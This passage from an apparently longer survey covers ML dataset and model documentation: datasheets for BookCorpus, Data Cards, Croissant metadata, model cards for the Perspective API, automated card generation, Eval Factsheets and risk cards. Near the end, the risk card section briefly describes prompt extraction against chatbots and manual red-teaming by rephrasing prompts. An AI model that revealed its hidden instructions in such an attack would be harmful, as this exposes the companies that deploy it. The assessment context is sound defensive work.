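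Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote the missing datasheet for BookCorpus in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. "Documentation debt" is the backlog that builds up when people use a dataset widely without describing it. No official public copy of BookCorpus remained, so they downloaded the files through a security hole in the makers' website and reported the hole. They compared the files with BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 imitation, and with a list of 411,826 books on Smashwords.

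Papers usually give the dataset's size as 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique. Of these, 2,930 occurred more than once, and six occurred five times. The files were filed in folders by genre, and at least some of the repeated books appeared under several genres. Another 98 files were empty.

Many books in BookCorpus carried notices that should have kept them out of the dataset. The statement that a book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times, and a request that readers who had not bought the book buy a copy appeared 788 times. The books were free on Smashwords when the researchers took them, but their writers had not agreed to this use and had no way to withdraw. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 of those now cost money (elsewhere in the paper they give 438). They conclude that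 distributing BookCorpus violated the copyright restrictions of many books, but leave it to legal experts to determine exactly how.

Romance accounted for 26% of BookCorpus, compared with 18% of BookCorpusOpen and 16% of the books listed on Smashwords. The comparison with Smashwords is slightly unfair because the BookCorpus figure includes duplicates and the site's default filter probably hid adult titles from the list. Still, the skew matters because some of the romances are sexually explicit. People who use a language model trained on these books may not expect explicit content, unlike adults who choose to read them.

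Here, the data became a problem when it was used in a new setting. Bandy and Vincent make a similar point about the duplicates, which did not necessarily interfere with matching books to films. But repeated text is a known concern for language models, and the makers of another large training set made an effort to remove it. A datasheet from 2015 might have listed the duplicates without anyone thinking them important.

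Bandy and Vincent wrote their datasheet too late to recover some information about the dataset. Anyone with the files can count empty ones or search for copyright notices, but the files do not show who collected the data, how much they were paid, or exactly when they did it. Bandy and Vincent had to answer "unknown" to such questions. They also could not reconstruct how the makers had cleaned the text, or be certain that their copy was the version used to train BERT. By contrast, Bender and Friedman could still ask Waseem about the hate speech tweets two years after that dataset came out.

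The delay did help with the questions about uses, however. By 2021, Bandy and Vincent could list many actual uses, including BERT and the GPT models, which did not exist in 2015 when BookCorpus was made. Even so, on the question of which tasks BookCorpus should not be used for, they advised caution with any task and left a fuller answer to future work. Their warning also came too late for the models already trained on the books.

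### An experiment with a jewellery chain

Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems, in the dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it, and had an average of three and a half years' experience. Boyd gave them all a fictional brief from a jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

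They also received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven randomly chosen participants also got a datasheet. In it, Boyd noted that the images came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented to publication.

Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning how to proceed. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about the plan and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

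Of the 11 participants with a datasheet, seven raised an ethical issue without prompting, and four of them first did so while reading it. Of the 12 without one, four raised an issue unprompted. The groups were small, though, and if datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

Ten of the 11 participants given a datasheet opened it, though three complained about its length and put it aside for a while. The one who never opened it was the only participant in the study who never named an ethical issue. Everyone in the group without datasheets named one by the end of the interview, but five did so only after being asked directly. Boyd therefore suggests that just asking engineers about ethics might help a great deal.

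Other conditions were also favourable. Boyd had created the imbalance in the photographs and so could describe it in the datasheet, which would have been impossible for a maker who had not noticed it. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. Participants who did not mention a problem may have seen one but thought it irrelevant to the task.

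Participants widely agreed that the photographs differed from what the jeweller's cameras would capture. One engineer read in the datasheet that each face was at the centre of its image, and realised that faces in footage from a shop would not be so neatly centred. To see this, the engineer needed both the datasheet and the jeweller's brief, which described where the software would run.

### Google's Data Cards

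Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) presented Google's successor to the datasheet in *Data Cards*. Over two years they worked with 12 teams on 22 cards for image, text, video and other data. They also asked 30 colleagues for examples of excellent documentation. None could think of one, but all quickly gave examples of bad documentation.

Data Cards differ from datasheets mainly in how they arrange information. A Data Card has rows of short blocks that get more detailed from left to right, whereas a datasheet is one long list of answers. The template covers 31 themes and asks about each at three levels. For sensitive information, the first question might be whether the dataset contains any, such as race or age. The second is whether the team collected it on purpose or whether someone could infer it. The third is why it is there and how it might affect the use of the data. Teams found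 the third kind of question the hardest because they had to put into words what they had never written down, but the answers were the most useful for judging risks.

Two case studies illustrate the benefits. One team had labelled people in photographs by apparent age, and its card showed that nearly 40% of these labels were "unknown". When reviewers asked why, the team added a section explaining that this was largely because many of the people were tiny, with about 30% of the boxes drawn around them covering less than 1% of the image. Another team was building a set of biographies to test translation software. Writing its card took about 20 hours, far more than the two to three that Bender and Friedman estimated for a data statement, and led the team to rethink how it had defined gender. Both teams wrote their cards after finishing the dataset, which made the work feel like more of a burden.

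The cards also contained errors that a neat template can encourage. Teams tended to copy the finished card of a similar dataset, repeating answers that were wrong for the new one. Some wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, which defeats the purpose of recording gaps because readers cannot tell whether a question did not apply or nobody could answer it.

Data Cards document more about how a dataset is used than datasheets do. Pushkarna and colleagues divide a dataset's life into stages, including an "experience" stage that covers what happens when people use the data in research or products. This includes unexpected performance, changes made for a particular task, and later outcomes. A card can be extended after release, so it can cover uses that the dataset's makers did not foresee. But somebody has to report those uses back to the makers, and the team that produced the age labels had no contact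 with the people who used its data.

The cards are intended for people who choose or review datasets and have access to technical help. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend a different kind of document for people who only use the finished products. They describe their evidence for the cards as qualitative and anecdotal, and they did not measure whether the resulting models were fairer.

### Uses without limits

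Researchers outside machine learning often describe their datasets in journal articles called data papers. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) examined 4,041 of them, published in two journals between 2015 and June 2023, using a language model to help extract the information. About 97% recommended uses for the data, but only 8% gave limits on how far the data generalise or uses to avoid. Among papers on data about people, 12% mentioned social concerns such as bias or privacy. Only 17 papers (0.4%) had a policy for maintaining the data.

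Giner-Miguelez and colleagues point out that the items nearly every paper includes, such as recommended uses, are ones the journals request in their instructions. This suggests that authors mostly supply what editors ask for. The share of papers that mentioned limits rose from 3% in 2016 to 12% in 2022, but the study counted any mention, however little detail it gave.

These figures are a few years old and cover journals, where editors and reviewers read each paper. They don't measure the cards on public repositories such as Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Software on these repositories now generates part of the documentation automatically, in a format called Croissant.

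### Croissant

Croissant is a standard way to describe a dataset in a file that software can read. MLCommons, a consortium with members from industry and universities, released it in 2024. The core of the file gives the dataset's name, licence, location and structure, so a program can find and load the data without a person working out what each column means. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) introduced an extension for responsible AI, which adds fields for the kind of information found in datasheets and data statements.

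The conference NeurIPS has gradually made the format compulsory for new datasets. In 2024 it only encouraged authors to supply a Croissant file, and Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) recall in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that the tools were still in their early stages. The core file later became a requirement. In 2026 the organisers added the responsible-AI fields, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. The hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) list the minimum:

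| Field | What authors must supply |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses they advise against |
| Biases | Who or what is over- or under-represented, and the likely effect on models |
| Personal or sensitive information | Details such as age, language, health or political beliefs |
| Use cases | What the data measure, and the uses for which they have or have not shown this to be valid |
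| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, and any safeguards |
| Synthetic data | Whether a machine generated any of the data |
| Source datasets | Links to the datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance activities | How people or software collected, labelled and processed the data |

Leaving these fields out can be grounds for rejection. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement in reporting after the ACL introduced its checklist. The rejection rule is stricter than that checklist, but 2026 is its first year.

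NeurIPS also notes that its preferred repositories, Hugging Face, Kaggle, Harvard Dataverse and OpenML, fill in only the core fields automatically. The responsible-AI fields in a dataset's Croissant file therefore stay empty unless the maker fills them in, even if the accompanying card is good. This division of labour fits Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation fairly well, since software lists the files and people write the parts that require judgement. A validation tool then checks that the Croissant file is complete and correctly formatted, and reviewers judge whether the answers are true and useful.

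The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for filling in the fields, discourages vague answers. Authors should give the actual distribution, for instance that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, rather than just write that a dataset "may contain demographic bias". The guidance also covers annotators' language background, location and pay, so it goes well beyond the datasheet on annotator information.

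MLCommons released version 1.1 of its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) in January. The format can now record the origin of a whole dataset, a file or a single entry, along with each processing step and the person or program responsible for it (MLCommons, 2026). These records could help with datasets such as BookCorpus, whose imitation, BookCorpusOpen, is also called BookCorpus2, BookCorpusNew and Books1, and is part of a larger collection called the Pile. If each version linked to its source, a developer could trace the text back to Smashwords whatever the file was called, though somebody would have to add the links for older data.

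### Fields that mention deployment

None of the fields NeurIPS requires describes an actual place of use, although several relate to deployment. Under limitations, the guidance tells authors to name settings where people should not deploy a system based on the data. In its example, the makers of a medical image dataset tested only on European clinical data should state that the results do not carry over to other healthcare systems. Under use cases, authors give the populations, places and input conditions for which they have evidence. Under social impact, they consider whether people might take a good test score as proof that a system is ready for use.

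MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* has a similar emphasis. It lists seven purposes for the responsible-AI vocabulary, including data labelling, safety and fairness, and regulatory compliance, but deployment is not one of them.

A doctors' surgery in Barnsley could still learn a lot from a well-completed record, for example that nobody had tested the data on Yorkshire speech or speakerphone calls. But the NeurIPS rules apply to researchers who submit datasets to the conference, so a company that trains a telephone system on its own recordings does not have to write such a record or show it to a surgery.

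Because Croissant files are machine-readable, software might one day compare a dataset with the setting where someone plans to use it. It would need a second record describing the surgery's callers, their accents and their phones in the same terms, which only the surgery could supply. Another difficulty is that most of the relevant Croissant fields contain prose, which is harder to compare automatically than codes or numbers.

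Version 1.1 does add usage policies that software can enforce, but these deal with consent and licensing.

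## Model cards and the Perspective API

Datasheets and Croissant files describe the data that go into a model. Someone choosing a finished model also needs to know how well it works, for whom, and what its developer built it to do. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed a one- to two-page document to report this information in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*.

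Model cards were a response to cases where developers learned about a model's systematic errors only from the people affected. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and colleagues then measured such errors on darker-skinned women and other groups. Any documentation that came with these models gave buyers little help in judging whether a model would suit a particular setting.

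### Nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards. One describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The other, which supplies the examples in the table, describes the toxicity classifier behind Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments.

| Section | What it should contain | Entry in the toxicity card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact | A neural network that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed in 2017 |
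| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope | Supporting human moderators and giving feedback to comment authors; "Not intended for fully automated moderation" |
| Factors | People, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Words for frequently attacked groups |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them | Pinned AUC, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments about each group |
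| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and the reasons for choosing them | Artificial sentences, made by putting different identity words into templates |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the distribution of groups | Proprietary; includes comments from Wikipedia and *The New York Times* |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Results for each identity word, for versions 1 and 5 of the model |
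| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and what the developer did about them | Five guiding values; the model ignores a user's history, for privacy |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | The test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments |

A model card documents the application mainly under intended use and factors. Under intended use, the developer might write that a model recognises plants worldwide, or only in the Pacific Northwest. Out-of-scope uses work like the warning labels on toys. They cover technology that people could mistake the model for and related settings where they might try it. For instance, the smile detector's card rules out detecting emotions because the annotators judged only how the faces looked.

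In the factors section, the developer lists everything that could foreseeably change the model's performance, lists the factors the tests covered, and explains any difference between the two lists. The smile card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. The tests covered only gender and age, because the dataset of celebrity photographs had no labels for the rest. Someone who wanted to use the detector in a dim restaurant would know that its accuracy there was unknown. A card for the recogniser in Emma could cover Yorkshire accents and speakerphones in the same way.

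The card still describes the application the developer had in mind. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they like, so "transcribing English speech" would be an acceptable entry, but a surgery in Barnsley would learn almost nothing from it. Developers also cannot list a factor that nobody has thought of.

Model cards also include less information than datasheets about where the data came from. The training data section may contain only basic facts if the data are proprietary, and details about annotators belong in the dataset's own documentation. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggested attaching a datasheet or data statement to the card. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

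### Disaggregated evaluation

Mitchell and colleagues wanted the results in a card to come from disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. The table shows invented word error rates for a speech recogniser, with the same number of spoken words in each of the four combinations.

| Caller's accent | Handset | Speakerphone | Both |
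|---|---|---|---|
| Southern English | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Yorkshire | 12% | 32% | 22% |
| Both | 10% | 22% | 16% |

A developer who published only the average would report an error rate of 16%. Separate figures for accent and telephone, which Mitchell and colleagues call unitary results, would show 22% for Yorkshire callers and 22% for speakerphones. Only the intersectional result, which combines accent and telephone, would show the 32% error rate for Yorkshire callers on speakerphones.

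The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

An average error rate also depends on who is in the test. If 85% of the words in the example came from southern callers on handsets and 5% from each of the other combinations, the same recogniser would have an overall error rate of 9.6%. Mitchell and colleagues advise testing on people who resemble the expected users and also on harder cases. For a model meant for one workplace, the harder cases could include children, elderly people and others unlike the staff. Testing on them gives some warning of emergent bias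 if the developer correctly guesses who else might use the model.

Whether a model appears to treat groups equally also depends on the measure used. Suppose a smile detector catches 90% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of unsmiling faces in every group. In a group where 600 of 1,000 people are smiling, it reports 540 real smiles and 40 false ones, so 7% of the smiles it reports are wrong. This share, called the false discovery rate, rises to 21% in a group where only 300 of 1,000 are smiling, because the detector reports 270 real smiles and 70 false ones.

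In the sample card, this rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and the model missed men's smiles more often than women's. Which error is worse depends on the application. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching may care most about missing someone, while the people being watched may care most about false alarms. They recommend reporting all the rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritised.

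### The toxicity classifier

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A website could send a comment to Perspective and receive a score estimating how likely people were to see it as toxic. Jigsaw built the service with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. It opened in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. *The New York Times* was an early user and expected the tool to let it open most of its articles to comments.

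The first version of the toxicity classifier tended to misclassify harmless comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Abuse of particular groups is common in online comments, so a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. This is pre-existing bias that entered the classifier through its training data.

The card measures the problem with a variant of AUC, a standard statistic for classifiers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen harmless one:

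$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{toxic}} > s_{\text{harmless}}).$$

A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But calculating AUC within one group can hide the fault. Suppose harmless comments mentioning gay people score 0.7 and toxic ones 0.9, while other harmless comments score 0.1 and other toxic ones 0.6. Among the comments that mention gay people, every toxic one outranks every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But in a pool with equal numbers of all four kinds, the harmless comments about gay people outrank the toxic comments about anything else, and the AUC falls to 0.75. Pinned AUC similarly compares one group's comments with a background of others.

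By this measure, version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 was much more even. Before the card was written, users had already noticed the fault and the Perspective team had published its methods for reducing it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that teams might find such biases earlier if every launch required a card, but this case doesn't test that.

### Comments and machine-written text

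Researchers later began using Perspective to measure how often language models produced offensive text, because it could score thousands of samples without anyone reading them. Many benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, came to include it. Rauh and colleagues examined how well it suited this purpose.

Perspective scores text for toxicity, which it defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers who use the service cannot change this definition, even if they are interested in a different harm.

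The text being scored also differs from the classifier's training data, which consisted of online comments written in reply to an article or to other commenters. The classifier does not see the surrounding conversation. A language model can write a short story or several pages of advice, and Rauh and colleagues worry that a single word could raise the score of a long passage in which it was harmless. They mention that, in one large collection of training text, books had a higher average toxicity score than news or Wikipedia, which are closer to the classifier's own training data. That fits their concern but doesn't prove it, since novels may contain more insults than encyclopaedias.

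The Perspective API was intended to help human moderators, give feedback to authors and organise comments. Language models have many more applications, and the right amount of offensive language depends on the application. Someone building a new toxicity classifier may even want a model that can produce toxic text.

The last mismatch concerns the audience. Perspective is meant to protect readers, who might otherwise leave the discussion. Many language model benchmarks focus on harm to the people a text describes, who may never read it. Readers may also react differently to text from a machine. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, but a language model cannot belong to the group, even if it claims to. Moderators also have to weigh the harm of a comment against its author's freedom of speech, which does not apply to a model.

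### What the card prevented

Rauh and colleagues point out that Perspective's own model card listed automated moderation as a "use to avoid". Benchmarking differs from moderation because it does not remove anybody's comment, but in both cases no person checks the score. The 2018 sample card did not mention machine-written text, and its writers could hardly have foreseen how important such text would become.

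A careful researcher could still have learned from that card where the training comments came from, how toxicity was defined, and that the test sentences were few and very specific. The researcher could then have inferred that nobody had shown the scores to be valid for long passages of fiction. Rauh and colleagues used much the same information to make their case. But many researchers adopted the classifier anyway, so the card did not prevent this use. It is unknown whether the card dissuaded any website from fully automating moderation, because Rauh and colleagues analysed benchmarks, not moderators.

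The scores also appeared in papers about language models, separately from the classifier's card. Someone comparing two chatbots' toxicity scores would have had to find out which tool produced them, look up its card, and notice that the card was about newspaper comments.

According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. Researchers will then be unable to run the same classifier on new models, so they won't be able to compare new results directly with older ones. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and nine co-authors (2026) draw lessons from the closure for measurement in language research. Jigsaw has released some of its data, including a set of about two million comments, which could help someone train a successor, but the successor's scores would not be interchangeable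 with Perspective's.

None of the model card's nine sections covers how long a model will remain available, although the datasheet has a section on maintenance. This omission matters less for a file that people can download, but a benchmark that relies on a company's online service stops working when the company withdraws the service.

### How fully developers complete their cards

Hugging Face displays the introductory file of every model on its site under the heading "Model Card". It gives developers guidance on what to write but does not check the contents when they publish a model. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues examined a sample that included 50 cards for Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, plus others from GitHub and from companies. They graded the cards by hand against the nine sections and found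 that most teams did not provide meaningful and comprehensive documentation. The weakest areas included data collection, the interpretation of evaluation figures, and concrete ethical measurements.

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published a much larger study, of 32,111 cards. According to the summary in *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the cards varied substantially in quality, and their sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

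For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) searched 1,869 cards from Hugging Face's most downloaded models for ethical terms and got 656 hits. About 36% of a sample of these hits were irrelevant, for example because "bias" was a statistical term. This implies that a little over a fifth of the cards had any ethical content.

Much of that content was identical across cards, so Gao and colleagues grouped the copies before closely reading 265 documents, including some from GitHub. Developers wrote mostly about how a model might misbehave and what people should not use it for. They usually described the risks briefly and seldom gave other developers practical advice on reducing them.

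More recent results are no better. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) collected 123,013 model cards from Hugging Face in August 2025 for *AdaQE-CG*. They had a language model sort the contents into fields and give each field *i* a score, which they averaged over the set of fields *F*:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} \text{score}(i).$$

A missing field scores 0 and one that does not apply scores 1. Other fields score between 0.25 and 1, depending on the language model's confidence in the information. The fields for safety, ethics and performance added almost nothing to the totals. The lack of performance figures is the most striking, because Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards largely to get such figures published, broken down by group.

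Models with more likes tended to have more complete cards, with a correlation of 0.41. Well-funded developers may produce both better models and better cards, so this does not show that a good card attracts users. Cards for text generators, by far the largest category, were less complete than average. The sample was probably favourable, because Zhang, Sattari and colleagues kept only models associated with a scientific paper.

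Part of the gap comes from a change in expectations. *AdaQE-CG* has a safety field, absent from the original template, that includes deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that Mitchell and colleagues wrote their guidance before today's general-purpose models, which have many uses that the developer has not fixed in advance. The original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests, so a developer could follow it faithfully and still score zero on safety. Changed expectations do not explain gaps in performance reporting, because the template included performance from the start.

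### Prompting developers while they work

Bhat and colleagues also tried to improve model cards. Data scientists often develop models in computational notebooks, which mix code, results and notes. The team built DocML, a notebook extension that prompts people to fill in a model card as they go, especially the sections on ethics, and helps them keep it up to date.

They tested the tool in a laboratory study with 16 participants. Those who had it worked in ways that made the documentation easier to check and maintain, and thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical problems. Like Boyd's experiment with datasheets, the study was small and did not observe people at work, where they might ignore the prompts to meet a deadline.

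The timing seems sensible, since the Google teams that left their Data Cards until the end found the work more of a burden. But DocML can only prompt developers to document what they know, and they may not know where their model will be used.

### Cards that language models write

Other researchers would rather have software write the cards. In one of the least ambitious attempts, *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model move the text of 48 existing cards into a standard template without adding information. Where a card had nothing on a topic, the language model wrote "Not available". The median card lost 4.5% of its facts, and material was put in the wrong place in 1.9% of the sections and subsections.

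Toma and colleagues then generated new cards for the same 48 models from the models' accompanying files. Twenty-six of the cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section or subsection. The errors included speculation and citations that did not support the text. The associated scientific paper was by far the most useful input, while technical configuration files made little difference. The generated text differed most from the original in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

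The models in this test were unusually well documented. They were selected from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, and three-quarters of the English-language cards in that group were excluded because their descriptions had fewer than 1,000 words. Models without a decent card, where the software would be most useful, may also lack a good paper for it to use.

*MetaGAI* shows more precisely which fields are hard to recover. Zhang, Li and colleagues built reference cards from 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. They asked ten language models to write the cards from the paper alone. On average, the models filled more than 70% of the expected entries in explicit fields, such as basic model details, but less than half in ethical considerations and, for datasets, maintenance. The best performer recovered 79% of the entries in the model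 cards, but it had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to find the evidence for the reference cards.

Giving this model the code and web pages as well barely improved its scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble finding scattered details in long documents, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute the difficulty mainly to how little the sources contain. Both could be true. The language models they tested date from 2025, and stronger ones should be better at finding details, but they still couldn't find facts that were never written down. In one of the paper's checks, three language models drafted the section on ethical considerations and produced very similar texts, largely because they had little evidence to work with.

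The *AdaQE-CG* system first queries the paper and the web page to fill in each field of a model card, in up to ten rounds per field. If a field is still empty, the system writes an entry based on the cards of similar models. It may not copy unique facts such as the developer's name, but it may infer intended use and limitations. In the sample card for a programming model, the entries for the licence and the out-of-scope uses are both marked as coming from this second step.

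A borrowed entry fills the field but defeats much of its purpose. Under intended use, the developer states what the model is for and which uses they are prepared to vouch for. Two models with the same architecture may have very different limits if they were trained on different data. The borrowed entry may be a good guess, and the label at least warns readers to be careful, but "not available" would be more accurate and might prompt somebody to ask the developer.

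Human graders preferred the model cards prepared by human annotators. One group gave these an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the generated cards, and a second group gave them 3.50, compared with 3.32. Two language models used as judges scored the generated cards slightly higher. *AdaQE-CG* also cites a 2025 analysis by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues of two million Hugging Face models, which found that documentation was getting worse as more cards came from templates and software. Automatic generation could therefore produce many more complete cards without giving users much more information about where a model will work.

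### Documenting the test itself

Even a full set of results can mislead if readers do not know how the developer obtained them. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta, proposed a separate document for this in *Eval Factsheets*. It has 27 questions, some compulsory and some recommended, in five groups:

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Context | Who made the test, when and for what purpose |
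| Scope | Which abilities and properties it measures |
| Structure | Where the questions and correct answers come from, and how many there are |
| Method | How the test runs, and who or what judges the answers |
| Alignment | Evidence that it measures what it should, and its known weaknesses |

The purpose of a test may be to improve a model during development, choose between models, decide whether one is ready for deployment, or advance research. Bordes and colleagues note that these purposes place conflicting demands on a test. A test for developers should be quick and help them diagnose errors, while one for deployment should look for rare failures with serious consequences.

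Their factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, includes information that a single score can leave out. The test has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and another language model, GPT-4, compares the answers. GPT-4 agrees with human preferences about 80% of the time and tends to favour certain styles. The factsheet also lists safety and specialist knowledge as things MT-Bench is unsuitable for assessing. A company choosing a chatbot for medical advice would need to know this, but would not learn it from a model card that reported only the score.

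A model card can link to the factsheet for each test it reports, and many cards can share one factsheet. A factsheet for a toxicity benchmark would have named Perspective as the classifier used for scoring and had a place to record that Perspective was built for online comments. Anyone reading a language model's score could then have followed the link to that warning, without having to find Perspective's own model card.

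Somebody still has to recognise the weakness and write it down. Bordes and colleagues demonstrate the format on three well-known tests but do not examine whether it helps people choose or interpret tests better. Their examples also have gaps. The factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, leaves the size entry blank, although it gives the number of problems, 164, under limitations.

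## Risk cards and use case cards

A test can measure how often a language model makes a certain kind of mistake, but how much the mistake matters depends on what people use the model for. A chatbot that invents facts can mislead a voter who asks about a candidate, while a novelist may not mind. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduces a form of documentation based on this difference.

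Risk cards distinguish between hazards, harms and risks. A hazard is a possible source of damage, such as a bottle of bleach, and a harm is the damage itself, such as a burn. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A model's tendency to invent facts is therefore a hazard, and the risk it poses varies from one product to the next.

Derczynski and colleagues found existing lists of language model harms too broad for assessing a single product. They found model cards and data statements too narrow, because each describes one model or dataset even though many models share the same faults. They therefore gave each risk its own reusable card, called a RiskCard. An assessor describes the product's application separately and chooses the cards that fit it.

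### One risk per card

The table shows the fields of a RiskCard, with the paper's sample card for hate speech.

| Field | What it should contain | Entry for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short name for the risk | Hate speech |
| Description | What the risk is and how it shows itself | Derogatory speech about a group defined by an identity characteristic |
| Categorisation | The risk's place in published lists of harms | Toxic language; stereotyping |
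| Harm types | Who could suffer, paired with the kind of harm | Reader: psychological; group described: social; publisher: legal |
| Harm references | Evidence of the harm | A list of places where hate speech is illegal, and three academic works |
| Actions required for harm | What has to happen before anyone suffers | The publisher is at risk only if it does not disavow the text; the other harms need no further action |
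| Sample prompt and output | A real example, where possible | The start of a sentence about Black people, which a model completed with a racist claim |
| Notes | Anything else | A pointer to an overview of datasets |

Derczynski and colleagues list five parties who can be harmed: the model's provider, developers, people who read the text, people who publish it, and outside groups it describes, who may not know the text exists. They also list six kinds of harm. One is quality-of-service harm, where a system fails more often for some groups and leaves them with extra work, as happened to the Yorkshire callers whom Emma could not understand.

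The categories are meant to help assessors find relevant cards, but the sample card does not follow them closely. It lists "psychological" as a kind of harm, which is not one of the six. Its category code stands for stereotyping, while the accompanying text places hate speech under "demeaning social groups". These slips are small, but an assessor filtering a large collection by category could miss a card because of them.

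The field for required actions connects a fault in a model with the setting where the model is used, by recording what someone must do with the text before it does harm. Some text does harm as soon as someone reads it, while fake comments do harm when somebody posts them as genuine, and false claims when somebody presents them as true.

A second sample card, on prompt extraction, lists more conditions for harm. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions, and users may try to make it reveal them. The company is harmed only if an outsider obtains the real instructions, recognises them as real and then exploits them. If the chatbot invents plausible instructions, the first condition is not met.

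Someone writing a card for the language identifier in DiseaseAlert could have used the field for required actions to warn that the identifier's mistakes do harm when other software discards the misclassified posts.

### Assessing one application

An assessor first records the application, the exact model and the interface. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of a web page where users enter text, click a button and get a translation. The assessor then asks who will use the page, what they expect, what they will enter, how public the output will be, what people will do with it, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

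The answers help the assessor narrow down the cards. Members of the Reddit forum Wall Street Bets, for instance, happily describe themselves in terms that are insulting to disabled people, so a tool for that forum needs different standards from one for a school. If a general-purpose model has no particular use or audience, the assessor can go through all of them.

The hate speech card applies to the translation page, but not straightforwardly. A faithful translation of a hateful post is also hateful, and a user who wants to understand a threat needs a faithful translation. The assessor would mainly look for harmless sentences that become insults in translation. The legal harm on the card would arise only if a user published the translation without disavowing it. The first published set of cards is in English, so the assessor would also need prompts in the other languages and people able to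 judge the results.

Choosing the assessors is a separate step. Derczynski and colleagues consider members of a group the best experts on which stereotypes harm it, whereas assessing leaks of commercial secrets requires someone who knows data protection law and the company's policies. They recommend describing the assessors' backgrounds, and cite Bender and Friedman's data statements as the model. They also prefer assessors from outside the company that provides the model. A standard procedure and openness can reduce but not remove a company's conflict of interest when it assesses itself.

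The assessors then try to provoke each fault by hand. They might rephrase the sample prompts, repeat them, or put them inside a poem. They record every prompt they tried and whether it produced harmful text. Three bad translations in 60 attempts would show that the fault exists and roughly how hard it was to provoke. They would not imply a 5% error rate for ordinary users, because the assessors chose prompts likely to cause trouble.

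Assessors can add new examples to the shared cards. Derczynski and colleagues advise them not to name the model, since models change quickly and an old output would soon misrepresent them. But readers of the card then cannot tell which models had the fault. The assessment report names the model, but readers can see the report only if the company releases it.

Anyone with evidence of a risk can write a risk card, but the description of the application has to come from someone who knows the product and its users. For a surgery's telephone line, the supplier and the surgery would both have to contribute. The cards have no field for training data or for a link to a datasheet, although a developer can publish them alongside a model card.

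### Cost, speculation and upkeep

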